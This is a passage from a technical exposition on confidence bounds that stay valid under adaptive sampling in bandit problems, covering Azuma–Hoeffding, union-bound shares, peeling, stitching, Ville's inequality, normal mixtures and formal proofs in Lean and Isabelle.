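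Doob's theorem describes bets at fixed positions in the sequence, such as the first or the second, so it does not contradict the biased sample means of adaptive experiments. For example, a gambler who quits when ahead makes only fair bets, but the average result per bet is too high in expectation because the results determine how many bets are averaged.

This distortion can disappear in the long run. Melfi and Page (2000), in *Estimation after Adaptive Allocation*, showed that if an estimator converges to the true value with probability 1 on ordinary independent data, it also does so under adaptive allocation, provided the arm's count grows without limit. For the sample mean, this follows from the tape because m_{i,n} converges to μ_i as n grows, so m_{i,N_i(t)} has the same limit as N_i(t) grows. The greedy rule does not meet this condition, since it can stop pulling the best arm after a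 few pulls.

### Martingale differences

It is possible to do without tapes and follow the experiment round by round. For a given arm i, define

D_s = (reward in round s) − μ_i if the rule picks arm i in round s, and D_s = 0 otherwise.

The rule makes its choice before the reward arrives. Given the past and that choice, the expected value of D_s is therefore 0, whichever arm the rule picked. Probabilists call such a sequence a martingale difference sequence. Its running sum M_t = D_1 + … + D_t is a martingale, a process whose expected next value, given the past, equals its present value. The sum is also the quantity of interest, because

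M_t = N_i(t) · (sample mean of arm i − μ_i).

The number of terms is now t, which is fixed, although many of them may be zero. The terms need not be independent, so the factoring step in Hoeffding's proof is still unavailable. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality replaces it with conditioning on one round at a time:

E[exp(sM_t)] = E[exp(sM_{t−1}) · E[exp(sD_t) | past and choice of arm]] ≤ exp(s²/8) · E[exp(sM_{t−1})].

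The inequality holds because D_t has conditional mean zero and lies in an interval of length 1, so Hoeffding's lemma applies to the inner expectation. Repeating the step t times gives E[exp(sM_t)] ≤ exp(ts²/8). The rest of Hoeffding's proof carries over, with s = 4a/t, and yields

P(|M_t| ≥ a) ≤ 2 exp(−2a²/t).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and dividing by the count gives a confidence radius for the sample mean:

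√( t · ln(2/δ) / 2 ) / N_i(t).

This radius is valid at any fixed round t under any rule that meets the conditions above, but it can be very wide. With t = 10,000, N_i(t) = 100 and δ = 0.05, the bound on |M_t| is √(10,000 × 3.689 / 2) ≈ 136, so the radius is 1.36, which is useless for a mean between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's fixed-sample radius for 100 observations is 0.136, which is smaller by a factor of √(t/N_i(t)) = 10.

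The error scales with √t because the proof allows a factor of exp(s²/8) for every round. In the 9,900 rounds in which the rule picked another arm, D_s was 0, so the correct factor was 1. The resulting bound must hold even for a rule that always pulls arm i. The sum of 10,000 fair coin flips has a standard deviation of 50, so 136 is a reasonable allowance. For 100 flips, the standard deviation is 5, and the sum of the centred rewards cannot exceed 50 in absolute value.

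Replacing t with N_i(t) in the formula would give Hoeffding's radius at a random count, and that bound fails for the first-crossing sampler. A valid improvement keeps the smaller factor for the empty rounds inside the expectation, which leads to a supermartingale.

The simplest bound for the tape divides δ equally among all 10,000 possible counts and gives a radius of 0.254 at N_i(t) = 100. The Azuma–Hoeffding radius is narrower once the arm has been pulled in more than about 29% of the rounds. At 5,000 pulls it is 0.027, compared with 0.036 for the tape bound. However, the Azuma–Hoeffding bound applies only at a round fixed in advance, while the tape bound covers all 10,000 rounds simultaneously.

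The martingale argument has weaker assumptions. It uses only the range of each reward and its mean given the past, so an arm's rewards need not be independent or identically distributed.

### Machine-checked versions

Proof assistants are programs that check every step of a proof, so a formal proof about UCB cannot skip over the random count. The theorem can still assume the missing bound as a hypothesis, so readers need to check its hypotheses.

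Faber (2026), in *Verification of Discrete Upper Confidence Bound algorithm in Isabelle/HOL*, formalised a regret bound for UCB in the proof assistant Isabelle without using a tape. The file with the tail bounds, *Theory Discrete_UCB_Step2*, applies Hoeffding's inequality to a sum over a fixed number of rounds, in which an arm's term is its reward if it was selected and zero otherwise. The file assumes that these terms are independent, but they generally are not under an adaptive rule. Under the doctor's switching rule, for example, a failure with A in round 1 makes A's term in round 2 zero.

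The final regret theorem does not use that result. Instead, it assumes that UCB has probability at most 2δ of picking an arm whose random pull count is already at least 2 ln(1/δ)/Δ². With the same radius, the inclusion argument bounds this probability only by 2tδ.

The theorem also requires every arm to have a positive gap, including the best arm, whose gap is zero by definition. No bandit can meet this requirement, so the theorem is correct but never applies. One of the last lines of Faber's proof cites the two facts that produce the contradiction: the best arm is one of the arms, and no number is less than itself.

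In *Bandit algorithms in Lean*, Degenne and Rauber prove the step that Faber assumes. Their project contains regret bounds for UCB and for the plan that tries each arm a preset number of times and then commits to one. Lean Machine Learning's *Defining an Algorithm*, a tutorial for a library that uses the same framework, gives the definitions. The next arm must have the distribution that the rule prescribes given the history, and the reward must have the distribution that the environment prescribes given the history and the arm. A theorem then shows that any two processes satisfying these conditions have the same joint distribution. This theorem is the formal counterpart of the induction over rounds, and it allows Degenne and Rauber to prove a bound with tapes and transfer it to any other version of the process.

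Such a process must also exist, which the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem guarantees by constructing an infinite random sequence from a rule for each next step. *A Formalization of the Ionescu-Tulcea Theorem in Mathlib* (2025) describes how the theorem was added to Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematical library. Johannes Hölzl had already formalised it in Isabelle.

The Lean project's chapter on concentration inequalities states the inclusion for any set of "bad" pairs of count and reward sum. The probability that arm i's pair is bad after t rounds is at most the sum, over fixed values of k, of the probability that k and the sum of the first k entries on the arm's tape form a bad pair. The online outline stops at k = t − 1, but the sum must also include k = t because a rule may pull the same arm in every round. A second lemma compares the best arm with another arm. The probability that their counts are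 m_1 and m_2, respectively, and that the best arm's reward sum is no larger than the other's, is at most the probability that the first m_1 entries on the best arm's tape have a sum no larger than that of the first m_2 entries on the other's.

The UCB theorem in Lean Machine Learning assumes that UCB and the bandit generated the data, that the centred rewards are sub-Gaussian and that two parameters are positive. It does not assume a tail bound at a random count. Its regret bound is a sum over all arms with the gap in a denominator. The best arm's gap is zero, but Lean defines division by zero to give zero, so that arm's term vanishes.

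Lean also has the main tool for the martingale route, the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality. Degenne added it to Mathlib in 2025, according to *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*. Another Lean library, FormalSLT, contains a checked Hoeffding bound for losses in [0,1] that holds at every sample size at once, the kind of bound needed for the inclusion.

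## Covering every sample size of one arm with a union bound

The inclusion argument still needs radii whose failure probabilities, added over all the fixed sample sizes, come to at most δ. The direct way is to give each sample size n a share δ_n of the error probability and use the fixed-sample radius at that level:

r_n = √( ln(1/δ_n) / (2n) ), where δ_1 + δ_2 + … ≤ δ.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the sample mean then stays below μ + r_n at every n. All radii below are also one-sided.

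Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2016) show in *Adaptive Concentration Inequalities for Sequential Decision Problems* that if the stopping rule is unknown, a bound must hold at all sample sizes simultaneously, even though the experiment stops only once. Suppose the sample mean has a probability above δ of ever leaving its interval. A sampler that stops the first time this happens makes the bound fail with the same probability, so the bound does not hold at level δ for every stopping rule.

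### Equal shares up to a known horizon

If the algorithm can pull the arm at most T times, the simplest choice is δ_n = δ/T, which gives the radius √(ln(T/δ) / (2n)). Foster and Rakhlin (2023) prove this version in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*.

For T = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.05, ln(T/δ) is 16.8, while the fixed-sample bound has ln(1/δ) = 3.0. The radius is therefore 2.4 times as wide at every n, and reaching a given precision takes 5.6 times as many observations. Most of the increase in width comes from the first few thousand sample sizes. Extending the horizon to a billion widens the radius by only another 19%.

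### Shares that need no horizon

An experiment without a planned end needs infinitely many shares with a finite sum. Wijewardena uses δ_n = δ/(n(n+1)). Since 1/(n(n+1)) = 1/n − 1/(n+1), consecutive terms cancel and the shares add up to exactly δ. The radius is

√( ln(n(n+1)/δ) / (2n) ).

This radius is narrower than the equal-share radius while n(n+1) is below T. For T = 1,000,000, that holds up to n = 999. For larger n it is wider, because its logarithm grows with n.

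The division gives two thirds of δ to the first two sample sizes. At δ = 0.05 this share is wasted, because the radii at those sizes exceed 1 and the intervals cannot fail. Giving those two sizes no share and tripling the others keeps the sum at δ and cuts the radius at n = 100 from 0.247 to 0.236.

Shares of 6δ/(π²n²) also sum to δ. *BARS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses them in a rule that decides how many answers to draw from a language model before trusting the most common one. The experiments had a pool of only 16 answers per question, too few for the resulting interval to become narrow enough to act on, so they used a multiple of the estimated standard error as the width instead. That width controls the error only at the current sample size.

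A better choice of shares can reduce the ln(1/δ_n) term, but only so far. If the shares decrease and have a finite sum, n·δ_n must tend to zero, so ln(1/δ_n) eventually exceeds ln n. The law of the iterated logarithm allows a much smaller term, of order ln ln n, but no division of the failure probability among individual sample sizes can achieve it.

### Peeling

The union bound adds up the failure probabilities for every sample size, even though the bounds at neighbouring sample sizes nearly always fail together. The means of the first 1,000 and the first 1,001 rewards, for example, differ by at most 1/1,001. Peeling reduces this overcounting by grouping neighbouring sample sizes into blocks and adding only one failure probability per block.

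This requires an inequality that covers a whole block. Let S_n be the sum of the first n centred rewards on the arm's tape. Hoeffding's maximal inequality states that, for a fixed m and any x > 0,

P(S_n ≥ x for some n ≤ m) ≤ exp(−2x²/m).

The right-hand side is what the ordinary inequality gives for n = m alone, so including the earlier sample sizes does not weaken the bound. The proof uses a supermartingale. However, x is constant within a block. A single block up to m = 1,000,000 has x ≈ 1,224 at δ = 0.05, so at n = 10,000 the radius is x/n ≈ 0.122, ten times the fixed-sample value. A constant x works well only near the end of its block, so block lengths have to grow in proportion to n.

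Zhao and colleagues obtain the following adaptive Hoeffding inequality. For constants c > 1, a > c/2 and b > 0, let

f(n) = √( a·n·ln(log_c n + 1) + b·n ).

Then

P(S_n ≥ f(n) for some n ≥ 1) ≤ ζ(2a/c) · exp(−2b/c),

where ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … is the Riemann zeta function. The proof takes four steps:

1. Cut the sample sizes into blocks. Block k, for k = 0, 1, 2, …, contains every n with c^k ≤ n < c^(k+1).
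2. Flatten the boundary. Since f increases with n, a crossing in block k requires S_n to reach at least f(c^k) = √(c^k · (a·ln(k+1) + b)) before n reaches c^(k+1).
3. Apply the maximal inequality with x = f(c^k) and c^(k+1) as the upper limit on m. The powers of c cancel except for one factor, and the probability is at most exp(−(2/c)(a·ln(k+1) + b)) = (k+1)^(−2a/c) · exp(−2b/c).
4. Add up the blocks. The sum over k is ζ(2a/c) · exp(−2b/c), which is finite because 2a/c is greater than 1.

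Block k receives a share of δ proportional to (k+1)^(−2a/c), and a sample size n lies in the block numbered roughly log_c n. The logarithm of the share therefore adds a term of order ln ln n. With c = 1.1, 145 blocks cover the first million sample sizes, and ln 145 is about 5, while ln 1,000,000 is about 13.8.

The choice of c involves a trade-off. Long blocks are few, but the flattened boundary matches f only at the start of each one and falls further below it towards the end. The price of this gap is an exponent with the factor 2/c in place of 2. Short blocks lose less to flattening but are more numerous. As c approaches 1 and a approaches 1/2, f(n) approaches the growth rate that the law of the iterated logarithm requires for a fair coin, but ζ(2a/c) becomes infinite. Zhao and colleagues recommend a = 0.6 and c = 1.1, for which the error probability is at most 12·exp(−1.8b). At δ = 0.05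 this gives b ≈ 3.04 and a radius of

√( (0.6·ln(log_1.1 n + 1) + 3.04) / n ).

The shares δ/(n(n+1)) still give a narrower radius up to n = 42, and the adaptive Hoeffding radius is narrower from then on.

### What the simulations found

Zhao and colleagues simulated 1,000 unbiased random walks and drew both boundaries at δ = 0.05. About 25% of the walks crossed the fixed-sample boundary before step 100,000. None crossed the new one, although its guarantee only limits the crossing probability to 5%. Zero crossings in 1,000 walks suggest a true rate below about 0.3% over that period, so the inequality is loose.

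A second experiment measured the effect of this slack on a test that decides whether a mean μ is positive or negative. The test samples until the running sum reaches f(n) or −f(n). The guarantee needs a bound on only one tail, because when μ is positive, the test errs only by reaching the lower boundary. Each reward was 1/2 or −1/2, δ was again 0.05, and the results were averaged over 100 runs.

The test was almost always right. When Zhao and colleagues replaced f(n) with f(n)/2, it finished about four times as fast, but its accuracy fell below the required 95%, especially for means close to zero. The speed-up is expected, because the drift nμ overtakes a boundary c√n at n = (c/μ)², so halving c divides the required sample size by four.

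They took this as evidence that the bound is very tight in practice. The result shows that halving the boundary is unsafe, but a smaller reduction might still be safe. The halved boundary gives radii of 0.116 at n = 100 and 0.0120 at n = 10,000, close to the fixed-sample radii of 0.122 and 0.0122. The experiment therefore effectively ran a sequential test with the uncorrected Hoeffding bound.

The full boundary still used at most a tenth as many samples as two earlier algorithms for the same problem. Those algorithms have similar asymptotic guarantees, so the difference comes from constants that theoretical analyses usually omit.

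### Other bounds built by peeling

Jamieson, Malloy and colleagues (2013), in *lil' UCB*, had already proved a finite-sample version of the law of the iterated logarithm. The asymptotic law describes what happens eventually, while their inequality holds from the first observation. For rewards in [0,1] their radius is

(1 + √ε) · √( (1 + ε) · ln( ln((1+ε)n) / ω ) / (2n) ),

where ε sets the block length. They bound the sum at the start of each block with the fixed-sample inequality and the change since then with the maximal inequality. Adding the two allowances produces the factor 1 + √ε.

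The parameter ω is not the error probability, though it is easy to mistake for it, because the original paper calls it δ. The actual error probability is at most

((2 + ε)/ε) · (ω / ln(1+ε))^(1+ε).

With the recommended ε = 0.01, an error probability of 0.05 requires ω to be about 2.7 millionths. Setting ω = 0.05 in the radius gives an interval that the theorem does not cover. *lil'HDoC* (2024), which looks for arms whose means exceed a threshold, restates the inequality with the conversion from error probability to ω written out.

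Zhao and colleagues say their bound is tighter by a factor of roughly 1.5 across the values they plotted. At δ = 0.05, the two formulas differ by a factor of about 1.3 in the radius, or 1.6 in the number of observations needed for a given radius.

Peeling also improves on equal shares when the horizon is known. Garivier and Cappé (2011), in *The KL-UCB Algorithm for Bounded Stochastic Bandits and Beyond*, keep the form √(x/(2n)) with a constant x and choose blocks that grow by a factor of x/(x − 1). Each block then fails with probability at most e · exp(−x), and there are at most x·ln T blocks, rounded up. The total error is therefore at most

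e · ⌈x·ln T⌉ · exp(−x).

For T = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.05 the solution is x ≈ 8.8, where equal shares needed 16.8.

Their theorem concerns the random count at one fixed round. Maillard, Munos and Stoltz (2011) observed in *A Finite-Time Analysis of Multi-armed Bandits Problems with Kullback-Leibler Divergences* that the same technique gives a maximal inequality, so the bound covers every sample size up to T.

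Garivier and Cappé also measure the distance between the sample mean m and the true mean μ more precisely. In place of 2(m − μ)² they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

d(m, μ) = m·ln(m/μ) + (1 − m)·ln((1 − m)/(1 − μ)),

which is never smaller and is much larger near 0 and 1. If one patient in 100 recovers, the simpler radius puts the upper limit for the recovery rate at 0.220. Solving 100·d(0.01, μ) = 8.8 puts it at 0.116, with the same guarantee.

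Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, replace the flat level in each block with a sloping line. They call the method stitching because it joins the lines, one per block, into a curved boundary. Block k can receive any share δ/h(k) as long as the numbers 1/h(k) sum to at most 1.

Ramdas (2018), in lecture notes entitled *Stitching for subGamma/subGaussian boundaries*, explains why this narrows the interval: a line can rise with the boundary, and choosing it to be best at the geometric centre of the block makes it equally loose at both ends. When each block doubles the sample size, a flat level costs a factor of √2 in width, while the sloping line costs only about 1.5%. Howard and colleagues can therefore use long blocks, and so have fewer of them to pay for. Their explicit example, rescaled to rewards in [0,1], has the radius

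0.85 · √( (ln ln(2n) + 0.72·ln(5.2/δ)) / n ).

### The radii compared

At δ = 0.05 the one-sided radii are as follows:

| Bound | n = 100 | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sample, valid at one preset n | 0.122 | 0.0122 | 0.00122 |
| Equal shares, T = 1,000,000 | 0.290 | 0.0290 | 0.00290 |
| Shares δ/(n(n+1)) | 0.247 | 0.0327 | 0.00391 |
| Adaptive Hoeffding, Zhao and colleagues | 0.232 | 0.0241 | 0.00246 |
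| Iterated logarithm with ε = 0.01, Jamieson and colleagues | 0.296 | 0.0303 | 0.00307 |
| Peeling with T = 1,000,000, Garivier and Cappé | 0.210 | 0.0210 | 0.00210 |
| Stitching, Howard and colleagues | 0.190 | 0.0202 | 0.00209 |

A slower growth rate does not guarantee a narrower interval. The iterated-logarithm bound of Jamieson and colleagues gives a wider interval than either elementary construction at n = 100, and it is still wider than equal shares at a million observations.

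Simple methods also have an advantage when the horizon is short. With T = 1,000, equal shares give a radius of 0.223 at n = 100, which is narrower than the adaptive Hoeffding radius. If a proof only needs the right order of magnitude, the shares δ/(n(n+1)) are usually enough, and a reader can check in one line that they sum to δ.

Covering every sample size widens the interval by a smaller factor as δ falls, because the extra term does not depend on δ. Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration*, use the adaptive Hoeffding inequality to test whether a program treats two groups fairly, sampling until they can decide from the interval. They set the error probability δ to 10⁻¹⁰. With that δ and n = 10,000, the adaptive radius is 1.2 times the fixed-sample radius, compared with almost 2 times at δ = 0.05.

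The tool finished in 697 seconds on a neural network with about 16 million parameters. It may never finish if the program lies exactly on the fairness threshold, because a valid interval would keep containing the threshold no matter how much data the tool collected.

Replacing Hoeffding's inequality with a sharper one can narrow the interval further. Kuchibhotla and Zheng (2020) build a time-uniform bound for bounded rewards from Bentkus's inequality, and report that it improves on bounds built from Hoeffding's or Bernstein's.

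### Looking only at spaced times

A procedure that checks its data only at sample sizes 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on can apply the fixed-sample bound at each look, with failure probability δ/(k(k+1)) at the k-th look, and needs no maximal inequality. At δ = 0.05, the radius at the eighth look (n = 128) is 0.169, compared with 0.206 for the adaptive Hoeffding bound.

The disadvantage is the wait between looks. Suppose a clinic wants to stop as soon as its radius is at most 0.1. With doubling looks it stops at 512 patients, while continuous monitoring with the adaptive Hoeffding bound takes about 560. If the target is 0.08, the radius at 512 is slightly too wide, so the clinic has to continue to 1,024, while continuous monitoring would stop at about 880.

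Spaced looks are therefore the better choice when data arrive in batches, when each analysis takes considerable time or money, or when an algorithm makes decisions only at the end of a phase. They suit UCB less well because it uses its intervals in every round. UCB could keep using the interval from an arm's last look, which remains valid but leaves out the rewards observed since then.

Checking more often reduces the wait. Zhao and colleagues also prove a version of their inequality for sample sizes that grow by a factor of c. It uses the same f(n), requires only a > 1/2, and has error probability at most ζ(2a)·exp(−2b), without the loss from flattening. They use c = 1.05, so the wait adds at most about 5% to the sample size. This version performed about as well as continuous monitoring in their test for the sign of a mean, and it was the fastest method they compared in their experiments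 on finding the best arm.

An even sparser schedule of looks allows a narrower interval. Zhao and colleagues prove that for any boundary that grows faster than √n, however slightly, some infinite set of looks keeps the crossing probability below δ. This result does not apply to the fixed-sample boundary, which is proportional to √n.

### Errors in dividing δ

A common mistake when there is no horizon is to replace T with the current sample size n in the equal-share formula. The radius becomes √(ln(n/δ)/(2n)), which corresponds to shares of δ/n. These shares add up to δ(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit. At δ = 0.05, the union bound on the total error probability is 0.72 after a million observations and exceeds 1 after about 270 million, so it no longer provides any guarantee.

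The interval may be more reliable than this sum suggests. Its boundary grows faster than the law of the iterated logarithm requires, so with probability 1 the sample mean leaves the interval only finitely often. But this union bound doesn't prove coverage at level δ. To prove it, the analyst needs either peeling or smaller shares.

Extending an experiment beyond its planned horizon T also weakens the guarantee. Equal shares use up all of δ by sample size T, so continuing to 2T with the same radius doubles the bound on the error probability to 2δ. Organisers who may want an extension can reserve part of δ for it before they start, or choose shares that need no horizon.

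The shares can also have a finite sum that exceeds δ. In the lecture notes *Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kakade gives the n-th sample size of each of K arms the share δ/(Kn²). These shares add up to δπ²/6, or about 1.64δ, and Kakade absorbs the excess into an unspecified constant in the radius. This is legitimate in a proof about growth rates, but someone who uses the same shares in a numerical calculation with δ = 0.05 can only bound the failure probability by 0.082. Dividing each share by π²/6 restores the intended level, and at n = 100 with a single arm this widens the radius by about 2%.

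## Covering every sample size of one arm with a supermartingale

A union bound treats failures at different sample sizes as separate events and divides δ among them. A supermartingale, a process whose expected next value given the past is at most its present value, can cover all sample sizes with the whole of δ. This usually makes the intervals narrower, and the same method adapts to rewards that vary less than the worst case.

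### The exponential supermartingale

Let S_n be the sum of the first n centred rewards on the arm's tape, with S_0 = 0. Hoeffding's proof shows that E[exp(λS_n)] is at most exp(λ²n/8) for every real λ. Dividing by that bound and letting n vary gives the process

L_n = exp(λS_n − λ²n/8).

The process L_n starts at L_0 = 1, and each new centred reward Z multiplies it by exp(λZ − λ²/8). By Hoeffding's lemma, this factor has expectation at most 1 given the past, so L_n is a supermartingale for each fixed λ. It becomes large only when the sum is unusually high for its sample size if λ is positive, or unusually low if λ is negative.

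The same process works round by round in a bandit. The Azuma–Hoeffding argument used a factor of exp(λ²/8) for every round. Kaufmann and Koolen (2018), in *Mixture Martingales Revisited with Applications to Sequential Tests and Confidence Intervals*, include a factor only for rounds that pull arm i. For rewards in [0,1], the process is exp(λM_t − λ²N_i(t)/8), where M_t is the sum of arm i's centred rewards after t rounds. A round spent on another arm changes neither M_t nor N_i(t), so it leaves the process unchanged. Every bound below therefore holds with N_i(t) in place of n, simultaneously over all rounds.

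### Ville's inequality

Markov's inequality bounds the probability that L_n reaches 1/δ at one preset n. Ville's inequality gives the same bound for all n together:

P(L_n ≥ 1/δ for some n) ≤ δ.

The proof stops the process at its first crossing:

1. Let τ be the first n with L_n ≥ 1/δ, or infinity if there is none.
2. Freeze the process at τ by setting L'_n = L_n up to τ and L'_n = L_τ afterwards. A frozen process does not move, so L'_n is still a supermartingale and E[L'_n] ≤ 1.
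3. If τ ≤ n, then L'_n is at least 1/δ. Otherwise it is at least 0. Hence 1 ≥ E[L'_n] ≥ P(τ ≤ n)/δ, so P(τ ≤ n) ≤ δ.
4. This holds for every n, and the events τ ≤ n only grow with n, so the probability that a crossing ever happens is also at most δ.

This proof uses the first-crossing sampler, which made the fixed-sample bound fail in every run. Even stopping at the worst moment cannot raise the expected value above 1. *Time-uniform Chernoff bounds via nonnegative supermartingales* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) traces the inequality to Jean Ville's 1939 thesis. Many authors credit Joseph Doob instead, although Doob acknowledged that Ville came first.

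### One λ gives a straight line

For a positive λ, L_n reaches 1/δ exactly when

S_n ≥ ln(1/δ)/λ + λn/8.

The right-hand side is a straight line in n, and with probability at least 1 − δ the sum stays below it for every n. Dividing by n gives a one-sided radius of ln(1/δ)/(λn) + λ/8.

To make the line tight at a chosen sample size m, set λ = √(8 ln(1/δ)/m). The radius at n = m then equals the fixed-sample radius √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)), with no extra cost for covering every other n. Elsewhere it is wider than the fixed-sample radius at n by the factor

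½ · (√(n/m) + √(m/n)).

This is a 6% increase at half or twice m and 25% at a quarter or four times m. At 100m the radius is five times too wide, and it never falls below λ/8. A line is therefore a good choice when the experiment's length is roughly known, but not when it might run a thousand times longer than planned.

The maximal inequality used in peeling follows from the same line. Fix m and x > 0 and take λ = 4x/m and δ = exp(−2x²/m). The line becomes x/2 + xn/(2m), which rises from x/2 at the start to x at n = m. A sum that reaches x at any n ≤ m has therefore met or crossed the line, so

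P(S_n ≥ x for some n ≤ m) ≤ exp(−2x²/m).

The line also rules out smaller deviations before m and all deviations above it after m. A flat level at x leaves these out, so stitching improves on peeling with flat levels. The factor above also gives the 1.5% loss mentioned earlier for blocks that double the sample size, because n/m then stays between 1/√2 and √2.

The remaining loss comes from dividing δ among the blocks. Howard and colleagues note a benefit of this division in their work on confidence sequences, which are sequences of intervals that all contain the true mean at once with a stated probability. The probability of any crossing from block k onwards is at most the sum of the shares from k onwards, so a failure late in an experiment has probability below δ.

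### Averaging over λ

Each λ suits one range of sample sizes, and the analyst has to choose it before seeing the data. Herbert Robbins's method of mixtures (1970) avoids the choice by averaging L_n over many values of λ. The average is also a supermartingale that starts at 1, because the defining inequality holds for each λ and averaging preserves it.

For rewards of sub-Gaussian scale σ, the process to average is exp(λS_n − λ²σ²n/2), which is L_n when σ = 1/2. Give λ a normal density with mean 0 and variance 1/(σ²ρ), where ρ > 0 is a tuning constant. Completing the square in the exponent gives

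average = √(ρ/(n + ρ)) · exp( S_n² / (2σ²(n + ρ)) ).

By Ville's inequality, this reaches 1/δ at some n with probability at most δ. Solving for S_n gives the boundary

|S_n| = σ · √( (n + ρ) · ln( (n + ρ)/(ρδ²) ) ).

The boundary is two-sided without a further split of δ, because the density covers negative as well as positive λ.

With σ = 1/2, ρ = 100 and δ = 0.05, the boundary at n = 100 is ½ · √(200 · ln 800) ≈ 18.3, so the radius is 0.183. At n = 10,000 it is ½ · √(10,100 · ln 40,400) ≈ 164, and the radius is 0.0164. The two-sided radii compare as follows:

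| Bound, δ = 0.05 | n = 100 | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sample, valid at one preset n | 0.136 | 0.0136 | 0.00136 |
| Two lines, tightest at m = 100 | 0.136 | 0.0686 | 0.0679 |
| Normal mixture, ρ = 100 | 0.183 | 0.0164 | 0.00195 |
| Stitching, explicit example of Howard and colleagues | 0.200 | 0.0211 | 0.00217 |

In the earlier example with 10,000 rounds and 100 pulls, Azuma–Hoeffding bounded the arm's centred sum by 136. The mixture bounds the same sum by 18.3 and covers every round.

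A one-sided version averages over positive λ only. Howard and colleagues give a closed form that is very slightly wider than the exact boundary:

S_n = σ · √( 2(n + ρ) · ln( 1 + √((n + ρ)/ρ) / (2δ) ) ).

With the same ρ and δ, its radii at the three sample sizes are 0.165, 0.0153 and 0.00186, all smaller than the corresponding radii from the earlier time-uniform union bounds.

The mixture boundary grows like √(n ln n), so the stitched one is eventually lower. But with these constants, the mixture boundary is lower than the explicit stitched one from about 70 observations to about 80 million. Howard and colleagues show that any smooth density that is positive around λ = 0 gives the √(n ln n) rate. To reach the iterated-logarithm rate, the density has to rise steeply towards λ = 0, which tightens the boundary at very large sample sizes but loosens it at small ones.

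A mixture also improves on a union bound over the same lines. Suppose the density puts weight w_k on the value λ_k. If the sum crosses the line for λ_k drawn at error level w_kδ, that term alone brings the weighted average to 1/δ. The mixture boundary is therefore never above the lowest line, and it is lower wherever several terms contribute. Howard and colleagues prove that the exact one-sided mixture boundary cannot be improved in general, because some sub-Gaussian process crosses it with probability arbitrarily close to δ, so lowering the boundary at some sample sizes requires raising it at others.

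### Choosing ρ

The constant ρ sets the sample size m at which the mixture is tightest relative to √n. Minimising the boundary divided by √n gives a condition on x = m/ρ:

x = ln(1 + x) + 2 ln(1/δ).

At δ = 0.05 the solution is x ≈ 8.2, so ρ = 100 is best near n = 820. For n = 100 the best choice is ρ ≈ 12, which lowers the radius there from 0.183 to 0.152, 12% above the fixed-sample value. For the one-sided version, Howard and colleagues recommend the same rule with 2δ in place of δ.

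Setting m too high widens the radius more than setting it too low. Relative to 1/√n, the radius is about 18% wider at 100m than at m, but nearly three times as wide at m/100. It is therefore safer to set m near the smallest sample size at which the experiment might stop. Howard and colleagues note that few real experiments can run more than 100 times longer than their earliest possible stopping time, a factor well within the range that one ρ handles.

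The analyst must fix ρ before looking at the rewards. Trying several values and reporting the narrowest interval amounts to using the lowest of several boundaries, and the probability of crossing at least one of them can exceed δ.

The running intersection of the intervals is never wider than the latest interval, and it contains μ at the same δ because every interval contains μ on the good event. It still excludes values that an early interval excluded, even if a later interval contains them. If the intersection becomes empty, either an event of probability at most δ has occurred or the mean has changed during the experiment. Howard and colleagues recommend using the intervals without intersecting them when the mean may drift.

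*The concentration game* (Balsubramani, 2026) offers an explanation for the extra width. In the game, a learner spreads weight over a set of actions each round, and an opponent called nature moves the actions' scores within an information budget. The learner's regret equals a sum of three explicit terms, where standard analyses give an inequality. The optimisation over λ in a Chernoff bound also becomes an equality, so the bound is loose only when someone fixes a single λ in advance.

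For a single arm, the lowest height at n among all lines with error level δ is exactly the fixed-sample boundary, but the lines cannot all be used together at level δ. According to Balsubramani, knowing the horizon narrows the bound in two ways. It determines which λ to use, and it removes the slack that an always-valid bound keeps for times when nobody looks. The framework explains rates that, as Balsubramani says, were already known.

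### Replacing the worst-case variance

Everything so far uses λ²/8, which is the right allowance for a fair coin and too large for most other rewards. Ville's inequality does not depend on that choice. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues build their general theory on processes of the form

exp(λS_n − ψ(λ)V_n),

where V_n measures how much variation has accumulated and ψ describes the tails. Hoeffding's case is ψ(λ) = λ²/8 with V_n = n. Other choices turn the classical inequalities of Bennett, Bernstein and Freedman into bounds that hold at all sample sizes. If the process is a supermartingale, or stays below one that starts at 1, each λ again gives a line, now in V_n instead of n, and the lines can again be stitched or averaged.

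**Rewards of 0 or 1.** Here the exact allowance is available. Suppose an arm has had k successes in n pulls, and let q be a candidate for its success probability. For any alternative p, consider the likelihood ratio

p^k (1 − p)^(n−k) / ( q^k (1 − q)^(n−k) ).

If q is correct, the expected next factor is q · (p/q) + (1 − q) · (1 − p)/(1 − q) = 1, so the ratio is a martingale. With hindsight the best alternative is p = k/n, which gives exp(n · d(k/n, q)), where d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Since no one can choose p with hindsight, we average over p uniformly between 0 and 1. The confidence interval then consists of every q for which

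(n + 1) · C(n, k) · q^k (1 − q)^(n−k) > δ,

where C(n, k) is the binomial coefficient. In other words, a candidate stays in the interval while the probability it gives to exactly k successes is above δ/(n + 1). Ville used this kind of average in 1939.

If one patient in 100 recovers, the upper limit at δ = 0.05 is about 0.095, compared with 0.193 from the normal mixture with ρ = 100. If 50 in 100 recover, the radius is 0.155, so the bound is tighter for rare events without being looser in the middle of the range. Kaufmann and Koolen replace the uniform density with one built in two levels. They bound n · d(k/n, μ) for Bernoulli, Poisson, normal and other one-parameter families, with an extra term for covering every sample size that grows like ln ln n.

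The interval remains valid for fractional rewards in [0,1] if k is their sum and the beta function replaces the binomial coefficient, because a 0/1 reward is the worst case for a given mean. But the interval then uses only the mean of the rewards and ignores their spread, so an arm whose rewards all lie between 0.4 and 0.6 gets an interval about as wide as a fair coin's.

**Empirical Bernstein bounds.** These learn the variance from the data. Before each reward X_i, make a prediction P_i in [0,1] from earlier rewards, such as their average, and let

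V_n = (X_1 − P_1)² + … + (X_n − P_n)².

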